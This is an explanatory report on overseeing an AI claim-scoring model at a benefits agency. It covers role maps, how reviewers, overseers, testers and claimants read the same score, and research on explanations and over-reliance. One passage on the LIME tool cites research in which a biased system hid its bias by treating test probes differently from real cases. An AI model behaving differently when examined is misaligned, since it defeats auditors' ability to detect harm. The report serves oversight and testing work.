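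Under the map, the signature rule no longer applies, so the reviewer can pay the claim that scores 82 as soon as the payslips show it is sound. The team leader still helps with difficult claims, but only when a reviewer brings them to her.

Choosing a deputy needs as much thought as choosing the person they replace. If the team leader stood in for the overseer, she would be judging her own team whenever the overseer took a holiday, even though her knowledge of the work makes her the obvious choice.

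### Trying the map on two events

Suppose a reviewer notices that several claims flagged in one week came from people whose employer ran two payrolls in a month. He asks for payslips, pays the valid claims and reports the pattern to the overseer. If the map listed only the team leader as his contact, the report might stop with her, because she has neither the pooled figures nor the authority to suspend the scores.

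The overseer then has to decide whether ten reviewers' separate impressions indicate a fault. In a normal week the agency reviews about 250 flags, of which 75 are mistaken, with a standard deviation of √(250 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 7. The payroll problem adds 15 mistaken flags, which is only about two standard deviations and could be chance. But if reviewers also record the suspected cause when they ask for payslips, and two payrolls normally account for one flag a week, the overseer sees 16 where she expected one. She can then act in the first week instead of waiting until nearly the end of the month for the monthly alarm at 345 mistaken flags.

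She reports the fault to the developer and suspends the scores for the affected claims. If the developer blames the agency's data, the ten-day investigation begins and the scores stay suspended.

In the second event, which is harder to notice, the software company replaces the model one night without telling anyone. The agency reviews the 1,000 highest-scoring claims each month, so the reviewers' workload stays the same and only the choice of claimants changes. The version number in the log should show the switch if the company has updated it. A safer check is to have the system score the same 200 old claims every morning. If the model normally gives identical scores to identical data, the overseer can tell from a single difference that something has changed.

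She can then suspend the scores, but the agency would have to pay every claim in the meantime. Suppose the reviewers stop 720 claims in a normal month, of which 630 are improper and 90 are sound. The agency estimates that paying an improper claim costs $1,000 and stopping a sound one costs $2,000. The reviewers' time costs $30,000 a month, so the review is worth $630,000 − $180,000 − $30,000 = $420,000 a month. Suspending the scores therefore costs about $21,000 per working day, so the contractual right to return to the previous version is valuable. The independent tester examines the new version, and the director decides whether to accept it.

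Meanwhile, the overseer uses the logs to find the people whose claims went to review because of the changed scores. The appeals officers recheck any claim that a reviewer stopped, without waiting for the claimant to complain. This job is easy to leave out of a first draft of a role map because everyone is busy repairing the model.

### Common defects

A committee can advise on a decision, but one person should answer for it. An agency might make the director and the head of IT jointly accountable for the model, or give the job to a committee, because sharing accountability often looks more careful. When the model makes more mistaken flags, the director can then assume the problem is technical while the head of IT assumes it lies in benefits policy. The AI Act will require two people to verify some biometric matches separately, which is different because each of them answers for their own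 check.

Duties without power are harder to see because the wording can be almost the same. An overseer who may "recommend suspension" has much less power than one who may suspend. NIST suggests recording whether the person who receives a concern has the authority to modify, limit or stop the use of the system. For each row of the table, the agency can ask what that person could do immediately without anyone else's permission. If the overseer could only ask the director to act, the director has kept the power and should also keep the duty.

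The last defect is common in small teams, where the reviewer who stopped a claim also handles the appeal. He has already decided what the wage record means, and admitting a mistake may count against him. Giving the appeal to another reviewer is better, but the agency should also check that the second reviewer doesn't need the first one's goodwill when the first handles appeals against the second's decisions. The three appeals officers avoid this problem because they don't review flagged claims. They also report repeated mistakes to the overseer.

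## How different people read the same output

The benefits agency's role map lists the information each person should have, but two people with the same information can still decide differently. Suppose two reviewers open the same claim, which has a score of 82 and a wage record that shows twice the declared income. Both read the score correctly, but one concludes that the claimant has probably hidden a second job and stops the claim, while the other thinks something in the record needs checking and asks for payslips.

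Their disagreement could come from what they think their job is, what they know about wages, what they know about AI, or their personalities. The cause matters because an agency can redefine a job or teach someone about payslips, but it can't do much about their personality.

### Explanation and interpretation

*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a literature review published as NIST IR 8367, separates two ideas that computer scientists often treat as one. An explanation describes the mechanism that produced an output, while an interpretation gives the output a meaning for some purpose, so that a person can act on it. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation may be that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the driver's interpretation is that the car needs a mechanic.

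For the claim that scored 82, an explanation might list each input to the model, its weight and how much it added to the score. "The two incomes don't match, so find out why before paying" is an interpretation. People can have either without the other. An engineer at the software company might be able to reproduce the score exactly without knowing what a stopped payment does to a tenant, while a reviewer who doesn't know the weights can still know what to do about the claim.

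Broniatowski concludes that explanations mainly help developers, who need to find and fix faults, while interpretations are more useful to regulators, policymakers and ordinary users. He allows for exceptions, such as a developer who also knows the field and can work out from the mechanism what an output means for the people using it.

NIST's framework makes nearly the same distinction, but other writers use the words differently. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose definitions Broniatowski discusses, calls a model interpretable when its designers have restricted its form so that people can use it or so that it fits what they know about the subject. She calls a model explainable when it needs a second model to explain it. An agency that asked a supplier for an "interpretable" system could therefore get a short formula that its reviewers can't relate to a claim. It would do better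 to tell the supplier which decision the reviewers have to make.

### How a number becomes a decision

Broniatowski bases the distinction on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory of how people remember and use information. For AI output, it works as follows:

1. The person stores the output in detail, for instance as "82 out of 100". The theory calls this a verbatim representation.
2. At the same time, they form a *gist*, a simple meaning that draws on what they already know, such as "this one looks wrong". They don't derive the gist from the detail. The two form in parallel, so someone can remember the number without grasping what it means.
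3. They may form several gists of differing precision. The simplest sorts things into categories, often "some" and "none". A more precise gist ranks them as "more" or "less". The exact figure is more precise still.
4. They prefer to decide using the least precise version that still separates the options.
5. Their values tell them which option is better.

Two flagged claims both carry some risk, so a reviewer deciding which to open first picks the one with the higher score. She needs the exact scores only if something depends on them, as when the agency required a signature for any score above 80.

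In the report's medical example, the same number can lead to opposite decisions. A model estimates that a patient with a respiratory infection has a 5–10% chance of a bacterial illness, and recommends against antibiotics. An explanation would only give the calculation, which multiplies each symptom by its coefficient and adds up the results. An interpretation would be that antibiotics have almost no chance of helping, may cause side effects and could harm other people by promoting resistance. But an expert might take the same 5–10% to mean that a bacterial infection is possible, and prescribe antibiotics because "it's better to be safe than sorry".

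One doctor's gist is "virtually no chance" and the other's is "some chance", and both are fair descriptions of 5–10%. Whether to prescribe also depends on how the doctor weighs the two possible harms. If the chance is 7.5%, prescribing makes sense when an untreated bacterial infection is more than about 12 times as bad as an unnecessary prescription (0.925 ÷ 0.075). A doctor with a frail patient may think it is, while one who worries about resistance may not. According to fuzzy-trace theory, doctors would usually decide by the gist without doing this calculation.

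The theory also holds that people rely less on exact detail as they become more expert. Broniatowski cites research in which NASA engineers judged decisions about cargo launches as either "costly" or "costless". Novices have yet to learn which details matter, so they are more likely to apply a number as a rule. A new reviewer might stop a claim only because 82 sounds high, while an experienced one might ask for payslips because a wage that doubles for one month reminds her of payroll errors. However, Broniatowski warns that intuition can cause systematic bias when people lack the right knowledge or apply it to the wrong case.

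Most of the evidence in the review comes from research on medicine, reading and risky choices, and Broniatowski describes the data on AI output as preliminary. He wrote several of the cited studies with Valerie Reyna, one of the theory's main developers. An agency can't use the theory to predict which gist a particular reviewer will form, so someone has to ask the reviewer.

### What the reader has to do

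People in different roles need the output for different purposes, so they look for different things in it. For the claim that scored 82, the readings might be:

| Reader | Purpose | What the score might mean | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Find faults in the model | The wage record contributed most of the score | Check how the model handles payment dates |
| Reviewer | Pay or stop the claim | The two incomes don't match | Ask for payslips |
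| Overseer | Track the whole system | This employer accounts for many flags this week | Compare with a normal week |
| Director | Decide whether to keep the model | The model has found a possible saving | Ask how many flags are mistaken |
| Claimant | Get the money she is owed | The agency thinks she lied | Send payslips, or give up |

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) describes a field study that found this kind of difference. Business analysts treated a system's accuracy score as a verdict on its overall performance, while data scientists considered the types of error behind the score, such as false alarms and missed cases. A reader who judged the agency's options by accuracy alone would see no difference between having no system and stopping every flagged claim, although their costs differed greatly.

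The field study can't show that the role itself caused the difference, because data scientists also have different training from business analysts. Broniatowski cites better evidence that encouraging people to think about a problem from a medical or a statistical perspective influences how much they rely on the gist. If purpose has a similar effect in the agency, the same reviewer, given the same files and scores, might stop more claims when the screen reads "Is this claim fraudulent?" than when it reads "Is this person entitled to the money?"

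### What the reader knows about the subject

*Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) tested the same people on familiar and unfamiliar material, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of subject knowledge. The 96 participants were native English speakers living in the United States, the UK or Ireland. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that a neural network had labelled handwritten digits correctly. Half the digits were ordinary Arabic numerals, and the rest were in Kannada, a script from southern India. Participants saw a printed version of each digit before they began. The system explained every label by showing three similar digits from its training data.

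For each script, participants judged 12 correct labels and 9 wrong ones from the network. They recognised nearly all the correct labels in the familiar script and 90% in the unfamiliar one. They spotted 77% of the wrong labels in the familiar script but only 43% in the unfamiliar one. These percentages appear to leave out neutral ratings, because the counts Ford and Keane give for correct labels fall short of 96 × 12 = 1,152.

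Participants also seemed unaware that anything was wrong. They spent about 15.4 seconds on a wrong label in either script, and their trust in the system did not differ significantly between scripts. They rated the explanations for wrong Kannada labels 3.71 out of 5 for helpfulness. Asking reviewers whether they understand the output or find the explanations helpful is therefore a poor way to find out what they are missing.

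A difference in personality or AI training can't account for the gap, because the same people judged both scripts. The experiment does not show whether the explanations helped, because everyone had them. Judging a digit is also much simpler than judging a claim.

Still, the agency should expect something similar. Its reviewers may know employees' payslips well but have seen few self-employed people's accounts. If they recognised the model's mistakes at the same rates as in the experiment, they would release 77% of the sound claims from employees but only 43% of those from self-employed people. In the earlier cost comparison, reviewers had to release 58% to break even. The same reviewer could therefore be worth having for employees' claims but do more harm than good on claims from self-employed people.

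Subject knowledge can also help a reader see why a real pattern is misleading. Broniatowski describes a medical model in which a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk for patients with pneumonia. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. A doctor could see that the extra care explained the lower risk, but someone with no medical knowledge might conclude that asthma patients needed less care.

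Experts can still differ from one another. Ford and Keane summarise a study by Nourani, King and Ragan in which experts who first saw a system give correct answers later trusted it more than experts who first saw mistakes. The order made no such difference to novices, but they overestimated the system's accuracy. Two equally knowledgeable reviewers might therefore read a score of 82 differently because one joined the agency in the month of the payroll problem.

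### What the reader knows about AI

Technical training helps people find some faults. In another of Broniatowski's examples, an image classifier mistook a husky for a wolf because of snow in the background. An explanation tool highlighted the snow, and a data scientist who knew that models can pick up accidental patterns could use this clue to correct the classifier. He also cites a study in which people with a background in computer science were more likely to find a system useful and trustworthy if they understood how it worked. This suggests that they had a sensible reason for their trust, but later evidence is less reassuring.

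An early case study, *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), had suggested that people familiar with computing perceived explanations differently from people who were not. Ehsan and colleagues tested this with 96 students taking a university AI course and 83 crowd workers with no knowledge of programming or AI. All were aged 25 or under, and the two groups had similar levels of education. Participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded explorers.

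The robots made the same moves and differed only in how they explained them. One gave reasons in ordinary English, another simply announced each move ("I will move right"), and the third displayed unlabelled Q-values, which are numbers that estimate how much future reward each possible action will bring. Q-values show which action the algorithm rates highest, but not why. Participants ranked the robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly they seemed, how much confidence they inspired, and whether they deserved a second chance after failing.

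Both groups liked the robot that gave reasons, and their rankings of it did not differ significantly, but they disagreed about the other two. The students found the robot with numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, yet they ranked it more intelligent. The crowd workers preferred the announcements on every quality except intelligence, where they had no clear preference among the three robots. Overall, the students' odds of giving the robot with numbers a higher ranking were about 2.2 times those of the crowd workers.

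The written answers help explain this. Many students thought they could use the numbers to diagnose a fault, although few worked out what the numbers were. Some crowd workers took their confusion as a sign of the AI's superior intelligence, and one wrote that they "deemed it to be intelligent" because the output made no sense to them. Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups placed unwarranted faith in numbers, for different reasons, and that the students were more inclined to.

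The experiment measured opinions about fictional robots, so it can't show that AI training leads to worse decisions. Students may also differ from experienced engineers, and the two groups came from different places, which could account for part of the gap. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a technically trained reader will notice when an explanation is empty. If the agency displayed a column of unlabelled weights beside the score of 82, an analyst might trust the score because he thinks he could check it. A reviewer might also trust it, because she knows she couldn't check it herself.

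Practising data scientists can also misread explanations. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues as evidence that practitioners sometimes read too much into explanations and form false beliefs. At other times they underuse explanations because they lack the context.

Yang and colleagues propose a mechanism that may explain some of these mistakes. In their theory, people start by assuming that the AI will decide as they would. They then compare its explanation with the one they would have given, and become more confident in an answer if the two match. A person's belief in each answer is proportional to how likely they thought it was beforehand, multiplied by how well the explanation fits it.

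Suppose someone has to guess whether an AI labelled a photograph "toaster" or "quill", and is initially 60% sure of "toaster". The explanation highlights a feather. If she thinks this fits "quill" four times as well as "toaster", her belief in "quill" rises from 40% to (0.4 × 0.8) ÷ (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2), or about 73%. Someone who sees the same explanation but doesn't know what a quill is may think the highlighted area fits both answers equally well, so his belief in "quill" stays at 40%.

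To test the theory, Yang and colleagues asked people to predict an AI's labels for 89 images, with or without such explanations. Other participants marked the parts of each image they considered important for a given label. The theory's predictions closely matched people's answers (rank correlation 0.86). But the researchers averaged the responses to each image, so the result supports the mechanism in general but doesn't show how well it explains differences between individuals.

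A similar comparison might explain why the agency's two reviewers disagreed. Both see the explanation that reported wages exceed declared income. One would give the same reason for suspecting a hidden job, so she becomes more confident that the claim is improper. The other has worked in payroll and would expect the same mismatch if an employer had paid twice in one month, so the explanation leaves her about as unsure as before.

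### Personal traits

Broniatowski's review also covers differences between people that have little to do with their jobs. Numeracy, the ability to work with figures such as percentages, makes people less prone to statistical mistakes. It is partly a skill, so training may improve it. The Cognitive Reflection Test measures how readily people stop to think instead of trusting their first answer. The Need for Cognition scale measures how much they enjoy thinking hard.

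People who score highly on the reflection test are less susceptible to framing effects, in which the wording of the same facts changes someone's decision. The agency could tell its reviewers that the model is right about 700 of every 1,000 flags, or that it is wrong about 300. Some reviewers might stop more claims after hearing the first version. People who enjoy mental effort tend to answer several versions of such a problem consistently, perhaps because they notice that the versions are alike.

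Lee (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, studied how far people believed fictitious predictions about their own behaviour, which supposedly came from AI, astrology or personality psychology. People who believed the astrology also tended to believe the AI. Paranormal beliefs and a positive attitude to AI went with greater belief in the AI predictions. Cognitive style had no detectable effect, so the study found no sign that careful thinkers are better at resisting worthless AI output. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), which appears to report the same experiment, adds that older and more conscientious participants believed the AI predictions less.

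These results may not carry over to reviewers, because believing a flattering or plausible prediction about oneself is different from acting on a score for a stranger's claim. The lack of a detectable effect also does not prove that thinking style is irrelevant. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) notes earlier evidence that gender and educational background affect which explanations people prefer and how much they trust them, but describes knowledge of this link as limited.

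Even if a trait reliably predicted how people read an output, an agency could hardly choose reviewers by their views on astrology, and choosing them by age or gender could be unlawful. The agency can reduce the effect of some traits by changing the output, for instance by always giving the number of both correct and mistaken flags.

### Whether experience predicts the effect of AI

Radiology allows a more direct test of what a job title reveals, because researchers can compare many people who do the same work. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray diagnostic tasks. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict how AI assistance affected each radiologist.

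A manager would probably look at these facts when deciding who should work with an AI system. In the study, among people who already had a good deal of medical knowledge, having more did not reliably predict who would benefit from the AI. This doesn't mean that medical knowledge is useless for reading a scan. The finding is compatible with Ford and Keane's result, which came from comparing material people had known since childhood with material they had just encountered.

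Other studies of medical imaging had mixed results. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, a 2023 study, radiologists included the right diagnosis among their top three in 181 of 240 cases (75.4%) without AI help and 188 (78.3%) with it. Those with little experience gained the most, but the overall improvement was small enough to be due to chance, so this is weak evidence that beginners benefit more. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of a three-dimensional form of mammography, found no significant improvement for either junior or senior radiologists.

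*Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a meta-analysis, found that junior doctors using AI performed worse than senior doctors using it, after adjusting for the type of scan. Without that adjustment, the difference was not statistically significant. This result does not show that AI helped junior doctors less, because the meta-analysis compared how well the two groups did with AI, not how much they improved. If AI raised a junior doctor's accuracy from 60% to 80% and a senior doctor's from 85% to 90%, the junior doctor would gain four times as much but still be less accurate.

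The benefits agency could easily make the same mistake. Suppose its senior reviewers release more of the sound claims than its junior ones. They might read the scores better, or they might have done better even without the scores. To find out which, the agency would have to compare how both groups decide the same claims with and without the model.

### Explanations from language models

Most of these experiments gave every participant the same fixed explanation. A language model could instead reword the explanation for each reader, giving the developer weights and thresholds and the reviewer plain advice. This might reduce misunderstandings caused by unfamiliar terms or charts.

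Fluent wording could also make a poor explanation more convincing, and it can lead different readers to agree without making any of them better informed. For the robot that gave reasons, Ehsan and colleagues used a text-generating system that produced plausible explanations like those a person might give for the same moves. These explanations did not reveal the calculations behind the robot's choices, yet both groups ranked this robot highest overall.

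More recently, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) examines how explanations written by a language model that can process images affect people's perceived understanding of charts about AI decisions, and their perceived trust. Perceived understanding is worth measuring, since people may ignore a chart they find baffling. But researchers need to check it against what people can do, because Ford and Keane's participants found explanations helpful while missing most of the errors in the unfamiliar script.

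In *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems*, Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues describe an experiment on how different people read the same output. They plan to show medical students, junior doctors and senior doctors eight emergency-room cases and ask whether they would prescribe antibiotics. One group will decide without a model. The others will see output from one of two models, with an explanation that is a detailed account, a computer scientist's gist or a doctor's gist. This makes seven conditions.

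The team will ask participants how well they understood the output, record what they decide, and check which gists they agree with. Its two self-report scales are internally consistent (Cronbach's alpha of 0.90 and 0.94, out of a maximum of 1), so people answer the questions within each scale in similar ways. But Broniatowski and colleagues acknowledge that such scales can't reveal a misinterpretation. They expect people with a weaker grasp of the gist to defer to the model even when it is wrong, but this remains a hypothesis because they had not yet run a pilot when they presented the plan.

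More agreement with a model isn't always a sign of better understanding, so this part of the design needs care. The team expects people to agree with a model more often when they can interpret and explain its output, but someone who understands a model well should also be quicker to reject its mistakes. The questions about gist are more promising, and an agency could easily borrow them. It could ask all ten reviewers whether they agree that "a score above 80 means the claimant has probably lied". If four say yes and six say no, the agency has found a disagreement it couldn't have seen from the scores alone.

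### Whether a job title is enough

A person's job title is a reasonable guide to the decision they have to make, and therefore to the kind of output they need. For example, a reviewer needs to know whether to pay, and a developer needs to know where the score came from. The title is a much weaker guide to how they will read that output. People with the same title can have different subject knowledge, and the radiology study suggests that seniority and familiarity with AI may not reliably predict how they will read it either.

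Even a real difference between two job titles can be a poor predictor of how individuals perform. Suppose a large agency employs equal numbers of senior and junior reviewers. On average, seniors release 75% of sound claims and juniors release 65%, and individual rates within each group have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Each group's average is 5 points from the overall average, so seniority contributes 5² = 25 to the variance and differences within the groups contribute 15² = 225. Seniority therefore accounts for only 10% of the total variance. If the rates follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen junior would release a larger share of sound claims than a randomly chosen senior about 32% of the time.

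An organisation can make a title more informative by attaching conditions to it. If the agency let people become reviewers only after they had correctly judged a set of payslips, the title would show that they could do this. The title should cover only the skill that was tested, because someone who can judge payslips may still struggle with a self-employed person's accounts. The agency might therefore need to approve reviewers for particular kinds of claim.

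The agency shouldn't try to make every reviewer read the output the same way. A second reviewer is useful partly because she may notice something the first one missed. But claimants can fairly object if their rent depends on who opens the file. The best place to insist on consistency is in the values reviewers apply, because the agency has already decided that stopping a sound claim is twice as bad as paying an improper one. A reviewer choosing between the two should therefore stop a claim only when it is more than twice as likely to be improper as sound, which means the probability that it is improper is above two-thirds.

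Reviewers don't need to calculate this for each file. All ten can share the gist, "Stop it only if you think it's at least twice as likely to be wrong as right", whatever they each notice in the evidence. In a normal month, 70% of flagged claims are improper, so the flag alone only just meets the test. A reviewer who sees even one plausible innocent reason for the mismatch, such as a second payroll in the same month, should ask for payslips before stopping the money.

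## Choosing what information each role receives

The benefits agency controls what its reviewers see on their screens, although it can't make them think alike. It also chooses what to show the overseer, the independent tester and the claimant.

### The four principles in NIST IR 8312

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, published by NIST as IR 8312, propose four principles for AI systems that have to be explainable:

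- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for an output, or for the process behind it.
- **Meaningful:** the intended reader can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

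The explanation principle sets no standard of quality, so a wrong or unreadable explanation would still satisfy it. An explanation's accuracy is also separate from whether the output is right. For example, "Her reported wages are twice her declared income" can accurately explain why a claim scored 82, even if the claimant declared her income correctly.

To illustrate knowledge limits, Phillips and colleagues describe a system that identifies birds. It should report a problem instead of naming a species when a photograph shows an apple or a bird too blurred to identify. The benefits model could have similar problems with a self-employed claimant or a wage record missing a month.

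The principles can conflict, most often because a simple explanation leaves something out. Suppose the lowest score among the month's 1,000 flagged claims is 70. Of the claimant's 82 points, the mismatch in wages added 50, a recent change of address added 15, and twenty smaller inputs added the other 17, none of them more than 2. An explanation that mentions only the wages is easy to follow, but it omits the change of address, without which she would have scored 67 and the agency would have paid her without a review. A list of all 22 inputs would be accurate, but few reviewers would read it.

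Phillips and colleagues accept this conflict and let the level of detail vary with the reader, as a neuroscientist explains a finding differently to a colleague and to a friend. They don't say how much a simpler explanation may omit. One workable rule is for the agency to mention every input without which it would not have flagged the claim. In this case, those inputs are the wages and the address.

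An accurate explanation may also reveal something the organisation wants to protect. Phillips and colleagues warn that someone who collects enough explanations could work out how a proprietary model operates. A counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, can reveal less about the model. But if the agency wrote, "We would not have checked your claim if your employer had reported less than $2,640," a dishonest claimant would learn how much income he could hide.

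Many explanations come from a separate tool that tests a model from outside. One such tool, LIME, gives the model slightly altered versions of a case and fits a simpler model to its outputs. Phillips and colleagues cite research in which a biased system hid its bias by treating these altered cases differently from real ones. The agency's independent tester therefore shouldn't rely on explanations the software company supplies.

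### What each role needs

Engineers may give decision-makers a ranked list of influential variables and think they have explained a prediction clearly, according to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025). The decision-makers want to know how the prediction would change if they intervened, and whether they can trust the data. Paterakis and colleagues match explanations to domain experts, data analysts and data scientists. None of these groups includes the person the decision is about, so the agency would do better to start from the decisions in its role map.

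Extra information can also hinder people. Phillips and colleagues describe an experiment in which people predicted a model's output better when they could see less of how it worked, perhaps because the extra detail overloaded them. The agency should therefore decide what to leave out of each display as well as what to include.

| Role | Decision | Information needed | Leave off the main display |
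|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Pay or stop the claim | The figures that disagree; what the record can't show; how often flags are right and wrong; what evidence to request | Raw score; model weights; savings targets |
| Overseer | Investigate, or suspend the scores | Pooled flags, decisions and appeal results, compared with a normal period; model version | Names and addresses; persuasive accounts of single cases |
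| Independent tester | Certify a version or refuse | Test copy; all inputs and weights; past claims with known answers; error rates for each type of claimant | The supplier's own test results, until the tester has finished; the launch date |
| Affected person | Accept the figures, correct them or appeal | What the agency compared; what the system did; who decides; what to send and by when | Model weights; internal codes; other people's data |

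The raw score is the most debatable omission. It isn't a probability, but a reviewer can easily read a score of 82 as an 82% chance that the claim is improper. It is more useful to show that about 70 in 100 flagged claims are improper. If the agency finds that the rate is higher for claims scoring above 80, it can show that rate for those claims instead.

Even if the main display leaves out the score, the reviewer should be able to see it with one click, because the AI Act will require that the people overseeing the system can interpret its output. The claimant may also have a legal right to data about herself.

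### One claim shown four ways

Suppose the claimant declared $1,500 for March and her employer, who ran two payrolls that month, reported $3,000. The agency might present the claim as follows:

- **To the reviewer:** "Declared income for March: $1,500. Reported wages: $3,000. The record does not show paydays, so two payrolls in one month would look the same as a second job. A recent change of address also contributed to this flag but is not evidence about income. About 70 in 100 flagged claims are improper and 30 are sound. Request March payslips."
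- **To the overseer:** "This week, 16 flags with two payrolls as the suspected cause. Normal week: 1. Reviewers have paid 12 of these claims and are waiting for payslips on 4. The model version has not changed."
- **To the independent tester:** "Score: 82. Lowest flagged score: 70. With reported wages of $1,500, the score falls to 32. Without the change of address, it falls to 67. Correct decision: pay."
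- **To the claimant:** "You told us that you earned $1,500 in March. Your employer reported $3,000. A computer program selected your claim for a check because of this difference and your recent change of address. A member of staff will decide. If your employer paid you twice in March, or the figure is wrong, send us your payslips within 21 days. We will keep paying you until then."

The displays differ in detail but must agree on the facts. If the letter mentioned only the wages while the tester's record also listed the address, the claimant could fairly complain that the agency had hidden part of the reason.

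People often move because they can no longer afford their rent, so a model that adds 15 points for a new address may direct more checks at the people who most need help. This risk is easier to notice in the tester's version than in the others. The tester should compare how many sound claims the model flags among people who have moved and people who haven't.

### Reasons owed to the affected person

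Article 86 of the AI Act gives some people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The deployer must provide them for decisions based on the output of a high-risk system on the Annex III list, except for critical infrastructure systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

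The claimant whose money the agency has stopped could use this right. "We use automated tools to protect public funds" would be a poor answer, because it doesn't explain what role the score played or why the reviewer stopped the claim. The agency has the duty to answer, so its contract has to require the software company to give it enough information to do so.

Other EU or national laws can restrict the right, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. It also depends on the system being classified as high-risk, so it will probably have little practical effect before the high-risk rules begin in December 2027.

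US lenders already have a more specific duty. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses a consumer's application must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving the completed application. The lender must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The reasons must be specific, so it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. They must also describe factors the lender actually considered, which resembles NIST's accuracy principle. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act adds duties such as naming the agency that supplied it.

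The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant, and that a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against them. A refusal can therefore be accurate and specific but still leave the applicant unsure what to do. For example, a nurse who changed hospitals last month and is refused for "length of employment" won't know from that reason whether to apply again in six months. The benefits agency isn't a lender and these rules don't bind it, but it could adopt their standard of specific, accurate reasons and also tell claimants what they can do next.

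The reasons a human decision-maker gives can also be inaccurate. Phillips and colleagues review evidence that people often decide first and find reasons afterwards, and will even justify choices they never made. If a claimant asks in June why a reviewer stopped her claim in March, the reviewer's memory is a poor source. Reviewers already have to record a reason for each decision, so they should do so when they decide and list the documents they looked at.

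### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

An explanation that meets a legal duty to the claimant may not make the reviewer more accurate. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues gave people an AI recommendation and the AI's confidence in it, with or without an explanation. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People were right 89% of the time when they saw the recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the AI's preferred answer. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

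Those averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's preferred answer tended to help when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, people who saw the explanation did worse on the beer reviews and the LSAT. On the book reviews, people who saw the explanation did 5% better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes there were obvious to people, who may have learned to rely on it less.

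Professionals may not find faulty explanations any easier to spot. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians, whose diagnoses were 73.0% accurate without AI. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. Deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations.

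The explanations were heatmaps showing which parts of an X-ray influenced the model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted features such as bone density instead of the lungs, and some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

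Clinicians in this study did slightly better with the heatmaps, but the difference of 2.3 points could have been chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The study therefore does not show that explanations made them accept more wrong outputs. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have offset only about two-thirds of the harm from the biased models. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similarly modest result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding explanations raised it only to 88.5%, not a significant further gain.

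Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offer a reason for such disappointing results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will skip both and accept the answer. In five experiments, 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to over-reliance in easy mazes but reduced it in harder ones, where the explanations saved more effort. Participants also relied less on the AI's wrong answers when explanations were simpler or correct answers paid more.

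Checking a claim is harder than checking a route through a maze, which anyone can do by following it, because the wage record alone isn't enough to check a claim. The agency could make checking easier by adding a button beside the mismatch that sends the request for payslips, and by having the file open at the right month. These changes would probably help a reviewer more than a longer explanation of the score.

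Reviewers might also benefit from knowing how their earlier claims turned out. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,511 people predicted whether speed-dating couples would want a second date. Explaining the AI's predictions did not reliably make people follow its advice more closely, but telling them the real outcome after each prediction did. Neither improved their accuracy much. After seeing the AI do worse than their own first guess, people often moved away from its advice on later couples. A monthly summary may therefore serve the agency's reviewers better than the outcome after every claim, though the experiment didn't compare the two.

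### Explanations written by language models

Those explanations were mostly highlights, charts or short notes. Language models can write fluent paragraphs, which readers tend to like. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which general users found such narratives more convincing than the technical explanations alone in at least 90% of cases.

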